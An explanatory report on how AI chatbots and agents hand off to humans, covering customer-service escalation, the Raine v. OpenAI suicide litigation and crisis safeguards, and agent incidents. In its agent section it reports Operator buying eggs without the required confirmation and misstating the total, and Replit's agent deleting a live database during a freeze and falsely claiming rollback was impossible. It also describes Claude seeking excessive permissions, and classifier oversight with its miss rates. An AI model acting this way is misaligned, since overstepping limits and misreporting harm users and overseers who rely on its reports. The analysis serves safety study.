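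New York's proposal would require records of some of these failures. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a Chatbots Behaving Badly commentary by Markus Brinsa, explains that businesses would have to count the interactions they consider resolved without a single-step transfer, and the interactions with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The logs would also distinguish customers who reached a person from those who only entered a queue or were given another way to get help. A regulator could then see whether a button that appears to work mostly puts customers in a queue.

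This partly answers Fulop. A high rate of repeat contact is a useful warning, although some customers will return with a new question and others will never return. Chatbots Behaving Badly points out that the logs would not show whether the employee corrected the charge or returned the promised call. The city could learn more by checking a sample of conversations to see whether each customer's problem was solved, but this would cost more than counting transfers.

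California's law requires no such logs, so prosecutors will have to rely on complaints, investigations and whatever records a company keeps. A customer who gives up after ten minutes in a chatbot loop may never complain, and the company may count her conversation as a success.

### How pricing can discourage handoffs

Many companies buy their chatbots from software vendors, and how they pay can affect how readily the chatbot hands a customer over to a person. A vendor that charges for each case the chatbot resolves loses a fee with every handoff. One that charges for each conversation earns the same either way. One that charges for each human employee using its software may earn more if the chatbot hands over more work.

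A fee per resolution can give the shop and its chatbot vendor conflicting incentives. In the refund example, a review cost $5 and a wrong refund lost $20, so the threshold for acting alone was 75%. If the shop also pays the vendor $1 for every case the chatbot closes, right or wrong, and nothing for a handoff, then acting alone costs the shop an average of $1 + (1 − p) × $20, where p is the chatbot's chance of being right. The shop therefore prefers a handoff unless p is at least 80%. The vendor doesn't pay for wrong refunds, so, ignoring running costs, it earns the most if the chatbot never escalates.

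The vendor has other reasons to hold back, since a shop that loses money on wrong refunds may cancel the contract. But the vendor has more influence than the shop over how the chatbot behaves, and wrong refunds may take months to show up in the shop's accounts.

Paying only for correct resolutions would not fix this, because the vendor would still earn something on average by letting the chatbot try, however poor its chances, and nothing from a handoff. To fix it, the shop also has to pay for handoffs. If it pays $1 for a correct resolution, nothing for a wrong one and 75 cents for a handoff, the vendor earns more from a handoff whenever the chatbot's chance of being right is below 75%. At these prices, an attempt and a handoff also cost the shop the same on average when that chance is 75%, so both companies want the chatbot to escalate the same cases.

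Such a contract requires someone to determine which resolutions were correct. The cheapest method is to withhold the fee if the customer comes back within a few days. New York's 72-hour count would make this possible. But this method rewards the vendor when a customer gives up or doesn't find out within those few days that the answer was wrong. Moffatt applied for the refund six days after the chatbot's reply, so a 72-hour check would have counted that conversation as a success.

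Even a well-designed contract reflects only the two companies' costs. If the chatbot wrongly refuses a refund, the shop keeps the money and the customer loses it, so neither company has a direct financial reason to escalate her case. A legal right to reach a person helps her because she can use it whatever the contract rewards, provided she realises something is wrong.

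## Chatbots and users at risk of suicide

A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT has no counsellor on hand to take over a conversation. When a user writes about suicide, the company that runs the chatbot has to decide whether to alert anyone outside the conversation, and how much evidence it needs to do so. The best-known lawsuit on this question is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. The case is still pending, and its allegations are unproven.

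### What the Raines allege

According to *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was confiding in it within a few months. His parents allege that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from letting his family find out. They are suing for product liability, negligence and wrongful death, among other claims.

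The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored each of Adam's messages for signs of self-harm and flagged 377 of them, 23 with more than 90% confidence. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, yet OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. They also say the last photograph he uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk, although months of earlier messages made its meaning clear.

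If this is accurate, the system failed in two ways. It detected many warning signs, but the detections didn't affect what happened next, and it assessed the final image without the context needed to interpret it. A better classifier would have fixed only the second problem.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT conflicted: they required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and provide crisis resources, but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users to clarify their intent. Assuming good intentions makes sense when a novelist asks about self-harm, but a rule against asking removes the simplest way to tell a novelist from someone in danger.

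### OpenAI's response

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer of 25 November 2025, it said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also cited messages in which Adam said he had reached out to people who ignored him.

Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, because its terms prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm. The company says Adam told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, years before he used it. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that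 the complaint quotes selectively from the chats and that the company has given the court the transcripts.

The 377 flags and the 100 referrals could both be real. If they are, the system kept making the same suggestion while the danger grew. Adam's history is relevant to what caused his death, which is for a court to decide, but it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT responded well. Whatever its legal force, the terms-of-use argument is weak on safety grounds, because the people most likely to break a rule against discussing suicide are the ones who need protection.

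### What the courts have decided

The rulings so far have mostly been procedural. On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy in San Francisco ordered 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', to proceed together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the number as 12. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) left at least one related case for a later decision, which may explain the difference.

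The court found that the cases share questions of law and fact, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines. This finding is a reason to handle the cases together and doesn't favour either side. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed a related lawsuit to continue alongside one in the state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He also didn't decide whether ChatGPT was at fault.

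Families were still filing lawsuits in October 2026. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Another family's lawsuit, over advice about epilepsy medication, joins the coordinated claims. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026. Much of the litigation therefore concerns a model that is no longer available in the app, but Mathias died in April, after its removal.

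### Why this handoff is difficult

An AI customer service agent can give a clerk the order, the complaint and the decision needed. But a chatbot that refers a user to a hotline passes on no information, so the user has to contact a stranger and explain everything again, at a time when doing either may feel impossible.

The danger may also become clear only over many messages, whereas a customer who wants to cancel an order usually makes that clear in one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look ordinary until someone reads it alongside earlier signs of distress, which may be in a different conversation.

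Customers also want the handoff to work, but someone in distress may refuse help, deny that anything is wrong or give a harmless reason for asking. Users can easily mislead a chatbot that accepts every such explanation, but if it accepts none, it will treat nurses, novelists and bereaved relatives as if they were at risk themselves.

The cost rule for escalation gives little guidance for users at risk of suicide, because a missed case can end in the user's death, so almost any suspicion would justify a review. The rule also assumes that the burden of a review falls mainly on the reviewer, but in these cases much of it falls on the user, who may stop confiding in anyone after an unwelcome intervention.

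### From a hotline number to an emergency call

The least intrusive response is to refer the user to a hotline, such as 988 in the US, which takes calls and texts. Nobody else learns about the conversation, so a chatbot can reasonably offer the number on weak evidence of risk. But a referral helps only if the user acts on it. OpenAI counted more than 100 referrals in Adam's case, which suggests that repeating one may add little.

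A company can also change how the chatbot responds or which model responds. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. OpenAI said these models followed safety guidelines more consistently. The company also trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm instructions and direct the user to support.

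In May 2026, OpenAI described a further change, "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. Their accuracy matters because ordinary memory systems can keep a user's claim and lose the correction. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries.

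Telling someone the user knows is more intrusive. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, can alert a parent if a linked teenager's account shows signs of acute distress. These alerts can't protect adults, and three of the five people whose deaths led to the earliest of the coordinated lawsuits were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48.

In May 2026, OpenAI began offering adults an optional feature, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a brief message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in with the user.

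Human review reduces false alarms, but strangers at the company then read something the user may have told nobody else. Review also takes time, and although OpenAI aims to finish each one in under an hour, even that could be too slow for someone in immediate danger.

The most intrusive option is to call emergency services without the user's consent. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy (OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*). ChatGPT encourages users to call for help themselves.

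### How often these conversations happen

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*). In February 2026, it reported more than 900 million weekly users (*An update on our mental health-related work*). If the rate has not changed, that is about 1.35 million people a week.

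OpenAI's estimate is uncertain. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce a rate of 0.1%, two-thirds of OpenAI's figure, even if nobody was at risk. The company warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect and that its estimates may change substantially.

### What counted as a good response

OpenAI wrote guides (which it calls taxonomies) that describe ideal and undesired behaviour in sensitive conversations. Outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions. A good reply takes account of direct and indirect signs of distress, shows empathy and points the person towards professional help or people they trust. It also avoids affirming delusions that may be part of the distress.

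An automated grader applied these standards to more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The October version of GPT-5 complied in 91% of the conversations, up from 77% for the August version. The failure rate fell by about three-fifths, from 23% to 9%, close to the 65% reduction that OpenAI estimated for real conversations. OpenAI chose the test cases because they were likely to cause failures, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

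Clinicians also compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's. In challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, they found 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model, in a sample of 630. Across the sensitive topics they graded, the clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

Some of that 74% agreement would happen by chance. If half the replies were undesirable, two people guessing would agree half the time, so 74% is about midway between guessing and perfect agreement. The 91% score therefore measures how well the model followed OpenAI's guides, and qualified clinicians would probably dispute a fair number of the grades. Disagreement about whether a reply sounded cold matters less than disagreement about whether it was dangerous, but the published figure doesn't separate the two.

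### Single questions and long conversations

The independent evidence is older. A RAND Corporation study led by Ryan McBain, published on the day the Raines sued, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude (Fortune, 2025). Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk. The researchers then put each question to each chatbot 100 times, which produced 9,000 answers.

None of the chatbots gave a direct answer to any of the highest-risk questions, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones. But between these extremes, the rate of direct answers did not clearly differ among questions that the clinicians rated low, medium and high risk. Gemini gave direct answers much less often than the other two, which is safer for a dangerous question but unhelpful to someone who wants basic information for a friend.

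Each question in that study stood alone, so the results don't show what happens when someone confides in a chatbot for months. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

The Raines cite the company's own tests of GPT-4o as further evidence. The model had a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single question, but did worse in tests with several exchanges. The two tests may have differed in difficulty as well as length, so length may not explain the whole drop. *SPINE* found a similar weakness in its tests of factual errors and stereotypes. The longer a conversation went on, the more likely models were to have given in to a persistent user.

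OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. The figures it published in May 2026 are harder to interpret. Safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%". When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time.

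OpenAI did not give the underlying rates in its text. If "improved by 50%" means that the share of safe responses rose by half, the earlier share was at most two-thirds, since a 50% rise from anything higher would exceed 100%. That is well below the 95% from October. The newer test was probably harder, so the two results need not conflict, but a reliability figure depends heavily on which conversations a company picks.

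OpenAI has also begun simulating extended conversations about mental health, which lets it test dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. However, the simulated patients in the Oxford medical trial were easier to help than real people, so good results with simulated users in distress may not predict how well a chatbot helps real ones.

### How many people a detector would flag wrongly

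Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose a system checks one million users in a week, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose it detects 90% of them, or 1,350.

The other 998,500 users have no such conversations. If the system wrongly flags 1% of them, it flags another 9,985 people, and nearly nine out of ten flags are wrong. The table shows what happens at lower false alarm rates. The detection and false alarm rates are illustrative, not OpenAI's.

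| False alarm rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 88% |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 43% |
| 0.01% | 1,350 | about 100 | 7% |

Even a correct flag means only that the conversation contains the signs. Most people who have suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide, so far fewer than 1,350 of these users would be in immediate danger.

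The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. Showing a hotline number to 10,000 people who don't need it does little harm, but sending the police to their homes would do a lot. A company should therefore require stronger evidence for more intrusive responses, even though this means missing some people who need help. OpenAI describes the same trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

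Human review can remove many of the errors, but it requires a large staff. With 900 million users and a 1% false alarm rate, the system would flag about 10.2 million people a week. Checking them all at five minutes a case would take more than 21,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its review team for Trusted Contact as small, so the team can check only a small fraction of those cases.

Repeated flags are usually better evidence than a single flag. A user whose messages trigger 20 flags a week for several weeks is much less likely to be a false alarm than a user with one flagged message. The repeated flags add less evidence than they would if their errors were independent, because a novelist writing about suicide could also trigger 20 a week. But a reviewer who saw all 20 messages could probably tell the novelist from someone at risk.

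### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, among others. The law may well cover ChatGPT, even though OpenAI doesn't present it mainly as a companion, because the definition depends on what a system can do.

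An operator must have a protocol to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

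SB 243 requires only the least intrusive form of escalation, a referral to a hotline. The company decides whether to review a conversation, tell a parent or call for help. A chatbot that referred a user to a hotline 100 times could meet the duty to refer, although its operator might still break the law by not having an adequate protocol against harmful content. Under AB 1609, by contrast, a large shop has to offer human help to a customer who disputes a refund.

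Requiring only a referral is defensible, because crisis lines have trained staff, which a chatbot company may lack. But the annual count will include every referral a chatbot displays, whether or not the user calls. A rise could mean more users in distress, better detection or more false alarms. The state would learn more by asking crisis services how many callers came from a chatbot.

The law came too late to apply to Adam's conversations, so his parents rely mainly on older rules about defective products and negligence.

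### Privacy, choice and the police

People may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts precisely because no human is listening. If they learn that staff could read what they wrote and alert someone, some will stop mentioning these thoughts, and the chatbot can't then suggest help. Trusted Contact addresses part of this concern by leaving chat details and transcripts out of the notice to the user's contact, although reviewers can still see them. This also makes for a poor handoff, since the contact learns only that self-harm came up and must ask the user about the rest, but that may be enough if the contact is willing to ask.

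Another objection is that adults are entitled to decide who knows about their health. Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, supports naming a contact in advance because it preserves people's "choice and autonomy". A user can name someone while well and change their mind at any time. But the feature can't help people who never sign up, and someone determined to hide a crisis can remove the contact.

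Parents have a stronger claim to know about a child, and the Habibs' lawsuit illustrates the risk of not telling them. But a parent is sometimes the cause of a teenager's distress, and an alert could then make home more dangerous. Trusted Contact is only available to adult users, but letting teenagers name another adult, such as a relative or school counsellor, as a second contact would help.

Contacting the police carries the greatest risk. An unexpected visit can frighten someone in crisis, lead to involuntary detention in hospital or, at worst, end in violence. A chatbot company may not know the user's location or real name. If it acted on automated flags alone, most visits could be to people who were never in danger.

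The Raines argue that a reasonable system would have alerted the authorities after months of evidence. The risk of a false alarm is a much weaker objection then than after a single flagged message. Therapists can also break confidentiality when a patient's life is in immediate danger, though they know the patient and a reviewer has only the chats. The case for calling emergency services is strongest when a trained person has read those chats, the danger is immediate, and no parent or chosen contact can reach the user in time.

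## Agents that buy, delete and change things without review

A chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person acts on it, but an agent with access to a credit card or a database can do the harm itself. In 2025, OpenAI's Operator bought groceries that its user had only asked it to find, and Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on all changes.

### Eggs for $31.43

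OpenAI's Operator was an agent that controlled its own web browser on a person's behalf. OpenAI first offered it as a preview to people paying $200 a month. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. The NZ Herald republished his account.

Operator needed Fowler's logins for grocery delivery services, and those accounts held his saved credit cards. It found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his phone alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and paid another $18.24 in fees and a tip. It then reported the total as $19.68 instead of $31.43.

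Fowler had asked Operator to "find" eggs, and had let it add more only to check a price. It should have stopped at the checkout and reported what it had found. OpenAI's rules required Operator to get the user's confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company admitted that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and said it was examining why the agent "occasionally" failed to ask for confirmation, so this was probably not the only case.

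It would have helped if Operator had asked Fowler a question earlier, when it found the minimum order. Four boxes at $5.99 come to $23.96, so he might have been able to get 48 eggs for less than he paid for 12, depending on Mercato's delivery fees. Whether that was the cheaper option depended on how many eggs he could use, which only he knew.

Operator made another mistake that week, but this one cost Fowler nothing. He asked it to look for a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one at $13 a month. It had missed a minus sign, and the plan was $13 less than the $68 he was paying. The figure looked too low, so he checked the browser window and found the error. He had time to check because Operator had only reported a price and had not signed him up.

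### A database deleted during a freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's agent. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but according to SaaStr, it ran destructive commands after getting empty results from some database queries. It deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

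The public record consists mainly of Lemkin's posts and screenshots, and some details are unclear. SaaStr mentions eleven warnings in capital letters and links them to unauthorised code changes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin giving the same number in a video about the agent's other errors, including a database of 4,000 invented people. The warnings may therefore not have been about deleting data. Replit did not dispute the deletion, which its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025).

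When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model produced the explanation after the event. The empty results are more informative. A database that should have held over a thousand records appeared to have none, which could have meant a failed connection, the wrong database or lost data. The agent should have stopped and reported this.

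The agent did not need to ask whether it could run the commands, because the freeze already prohibited them. Training it to ask better questions would therefore have fixed only part of the problem. The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the software did not enforce it. The app's test and live versions also shared one database, which Lemkin's team had not realised.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation. The agent should have said it didn't know whether a rollback was possible. If Lemkin had accepted its answer, he might have lost the data for good.

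Within 72 hours, Replit announced separate databases for testing and live use, easier restoration, better agent access to documentation, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had ignored every instruction. SaaStr still doubts that anyone can enforce a complete code freeze on such platforms.

### Why less review raises the standard

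Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton open their paper on agent reliability with these two incidents. They argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when it automates a task than when it assists a person. Someone who reviews an assistant's work loses some time to its mistakes, but when an agent acts alone, nobody catches its mistakes before they take effect.

If an agent is right with probability p and a reviewer catches a share r of its errors, the share of actions that go wrong is (1 − p) × (1 − r). For example, if the agent is right 90% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of its errors, 2% of actions go wrong. Without the reviewer, the agent would have to be right 98% of the time to match that rate.

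If the reviewer catches only 14% of errors, 8.6% of actions still go wrong. An agent working without review would match that by being right 91.4% of the time. Requiring human approval therefore doesn't make an unreliable agent safe unless the reviewer notices its mistakes.

The calculation gives every error the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy scores do too, although deleting a file is more serious than making a formatting mistake.

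### Four conditions

Agents can do plenty of unsupervised work without asking questions. An agent that sorts holiday photos into folders can guess where each one goes, because the owner can move it back. The Princeton argument is more useful when broken down into four conditions that a developer or buyer can test before deployment.

One risk is that the action is hard to undo. In a rehearsal to test this, someone who didn't build the system tries to reverse a wrong action while the tester records how long it takes and what stays lost. Replit had a rollback feature, but a rehearsal that relied on the agent's advice would have failed.

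Another reason for an agent to ask the user is that only the user has the missing information. To test this, a developer can give the same records to several competent people who don't know the user. If they find the answer, the agent should look it up. If they can't, as with the customer's two open orders, the agent has to ask.

It also matters whether anyone reviews the action before it takes effect. A product can have an approval step whose reviewers still let wrong actions through. The best test is to plant wrong actions among the requests for approval and count how many the reviewers stop.

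Errors can also accumulate over a long run, either because later steps build on an early mistake or because the agent keeps repeating a small one. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an example of repeated small mistakes. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month, and Claude lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. Better models and oversight tools helped when Anthropic repeated the experiment at its own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Requiring confirmation for significant actions might not have stopped the discounts, since each one was small. Testers should therefore compare long runs with short ones and add up the losses.

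If an action is hard to undo and nobody reviews it, the agent needs a barrier, such as a confirmation step or a limit on its permissions. If the action also depends on information that only the user has, a barrier isn't enough, and the agent must ask for that information. If errors also accumulate, the agent should ask early, because an answer is less useful once much of the work depends on a wrong guess.

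### A draft email, a refund and a database migration

The table applies the conditions to three jobs. A database migration means moving a company's data into a new structure.

| | Draft email | Refund | Database migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to undo? | No, the user can edit or delete it | Partly, since the shop could ask for the money back but may not get it | Yes, without a tested backup |
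| Does only the person hold the missing information? | Often, such as what tone they want | Sometimes, such as which of two items arrived damaged | Sometimes, such as whether old records still matter |
| Does anyone review it before it takes effect? | Yes, the user reads it before sending | Only if a clerk approves it | Often only in part, with one approval for many commands |
| Do errors accumulate? | Hardly | Yes, if the agent misreads the policy and repeats the mistake | Yes, because each step builds on earlier ones |
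| What the agent should do | State its assumptions and write the draft | Ask for missing facts and stay within a spending limit | Ask before starting, practise on a copy and stop before deleting anything |

When an agent only drafts an email, answering a question about tone could easily take the user longer than correcting the draft. Asking is more worthwhile if the agent also sends the email, because nobody reads it before it goes out or can take it back afterwards.

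If the shop decides whether to review each refund by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of a single mistake, it will overlook the cost of repeated errors. If an agent misreads the returns policy and wrongly pays 200 refunds of $20 before anyone checks the accounts, the shop loses $4,000, although no single payment looked worth reviewing. A daily limit on total refunds would catch this sooner than a limit on each refund.

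If an agent gets each step of a 200-step migration right 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance of a flawless migration is about 82%. Practising on a copy makes those errors harmless. Before starting, the agent should also ask about anything the data can't settle, such as whether the company still needs accounts that nobody has used for ten years.

Stopping an agent at the wrong point can also do harm. Rabanser and colleagues describe an order fulfilment agent that sometimes charges the customer's card before checking stock and sometimes afterwards. If something interrupts the agent just after it charges the card, the customer may have paid for an item the shop doesn't have. A migration likewise needs planned stopping points at which the database still works.

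### How often Claude Code stops to ask

The best public data on how agents and people share control in ordinary use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the records and did not read them.

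Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These frequencies don't show whether it asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the count.

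| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
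| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply context or corrections, which accounted for almost a third of interruptions. Claude could perhaps have asked for some of this first. When Claude stopped on its own, it did so to clarify a vague or incomplete request only 13% of the time.

Claude Code at the time asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to automatic approval of all actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions.

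Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions are not typical of people who try the product, and they may have been more trusting from the start. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Even an attentive user can't interrupt a deletion that takes a second.

Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 73% of the tool calls made by the customers' agents and judged only 0.8% of the calls irreversible. It treats the 73% as an upper limit, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent making 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action.

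Human involvement was also lower on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on simple ones (87%). As the number of steps grows, approving every step becomes impractical and errors have more chance to accumulate.

### Approvals that people give without reading

Later data from Anthropic supports the objection that people stop reading frequent requests for approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

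A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore paid for a more direct test, in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits other evidence that reviewers become less careful with repetition.

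Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate model, called a classifier, checks whether each action is safe or risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Adding this kind of human review to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. A high block rate does not measure how often the classifier stops safe commands. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent and says that auto mode lets the agent work for longer stretches.

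Anthropic also analysed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting live data, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval don't make people safe, but notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

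Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts, so they don't approve everything by reflex. Users are well placed to judge from a plan whether the agent has understood the job. Judging a single command often requires technical knowledge, and the prompt may be the fiftieth that day. The objection that people approve by reflex therefore applies much more to frequent, routine prompts than to a few requests at points where the user has a real choice.

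A classifier can't replace those requests, because cancelling the boots and cancelling the birthday present are the same kind of command, and only the customer knows which is a mistake.

### Undo, permissions and previews

Developers can spare users many questions by adding an undo function, which lets an agent act on a reasonable guess and correct it later. Undo works well for files and code, where the effects stay inside one system, but less well for payments and emails, which involve other people. Someone also has to notice the mistake in time. Fowler noticed Operator's mistake because his card company sent an alert. Operator's own report gave the wrong total.

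Limits on an agent's permissions don't depend on its judgement. At Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but it would have failed anyway if Claude's own account couldn't grant that role. Willison also prefers to keep harmful tools and data out of an agent's reach. His main worry is prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page.

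However, permissions are often too coarse. The logins that let Operator see grocery prices also gave it access to saved cards. A separate account with no stored card might have solved that problem, but it wouldn't have helped someone who wanted the agent to buy the eggs. Likewise, a support agent needs permission to cancel orders, which also lets it cancel the wrong one.

A preview shows the person what the agent is about to do, for example "I will cancel the boots". Agents often fail to detect that information is missing, and a preview can reveal a wrong assumption that the agent has not detected. A customer who meant a different order can see the mistake by reading the preview. As with permission prompts, a preview has to show the effect of an action, not just the command.

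A question is still better than a preview when the job is long, because a preview of the finished work would come too late. A question is also better when the agent has no reasonable guess to show. A preview is usually enough for a single action whose effect is easy to describe.

### Developers' rules and European law

The safeguards that OpenAI described for Operator and those that Anthropic describes for Claude Code put the human decision at different points.

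| | OpenAI's Operator (2025) | Anthropic's Claude Code in auto mode (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | After the egg purchase, OpenAI said it was improving detection of ambiguous cases in which the model should ask | Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks |
| Assuming | The agent may continue until it reaches a significant or irreversible action | The agent may continue unless the classifier blocks it, and may then look for a safer route |
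| Confirming | The user confirms purchases, emails and other significant actions | Claude may ask after a block, and manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session |
| Strictest limits | The user must watch the agent on sites such as banks, and it should decline some tasks, such as job applications | The classifier should never approve sending secrets or code to outsiders |

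Operator's rule is easier for a user to understand, since every purchase should need a confirmation. But it relied on the agent to recognise when the rule applied, and the agent failed to do so when it bought the eggs. Auto mode uses a separate check, so a single mistake by the agent is less likely to cause harm.

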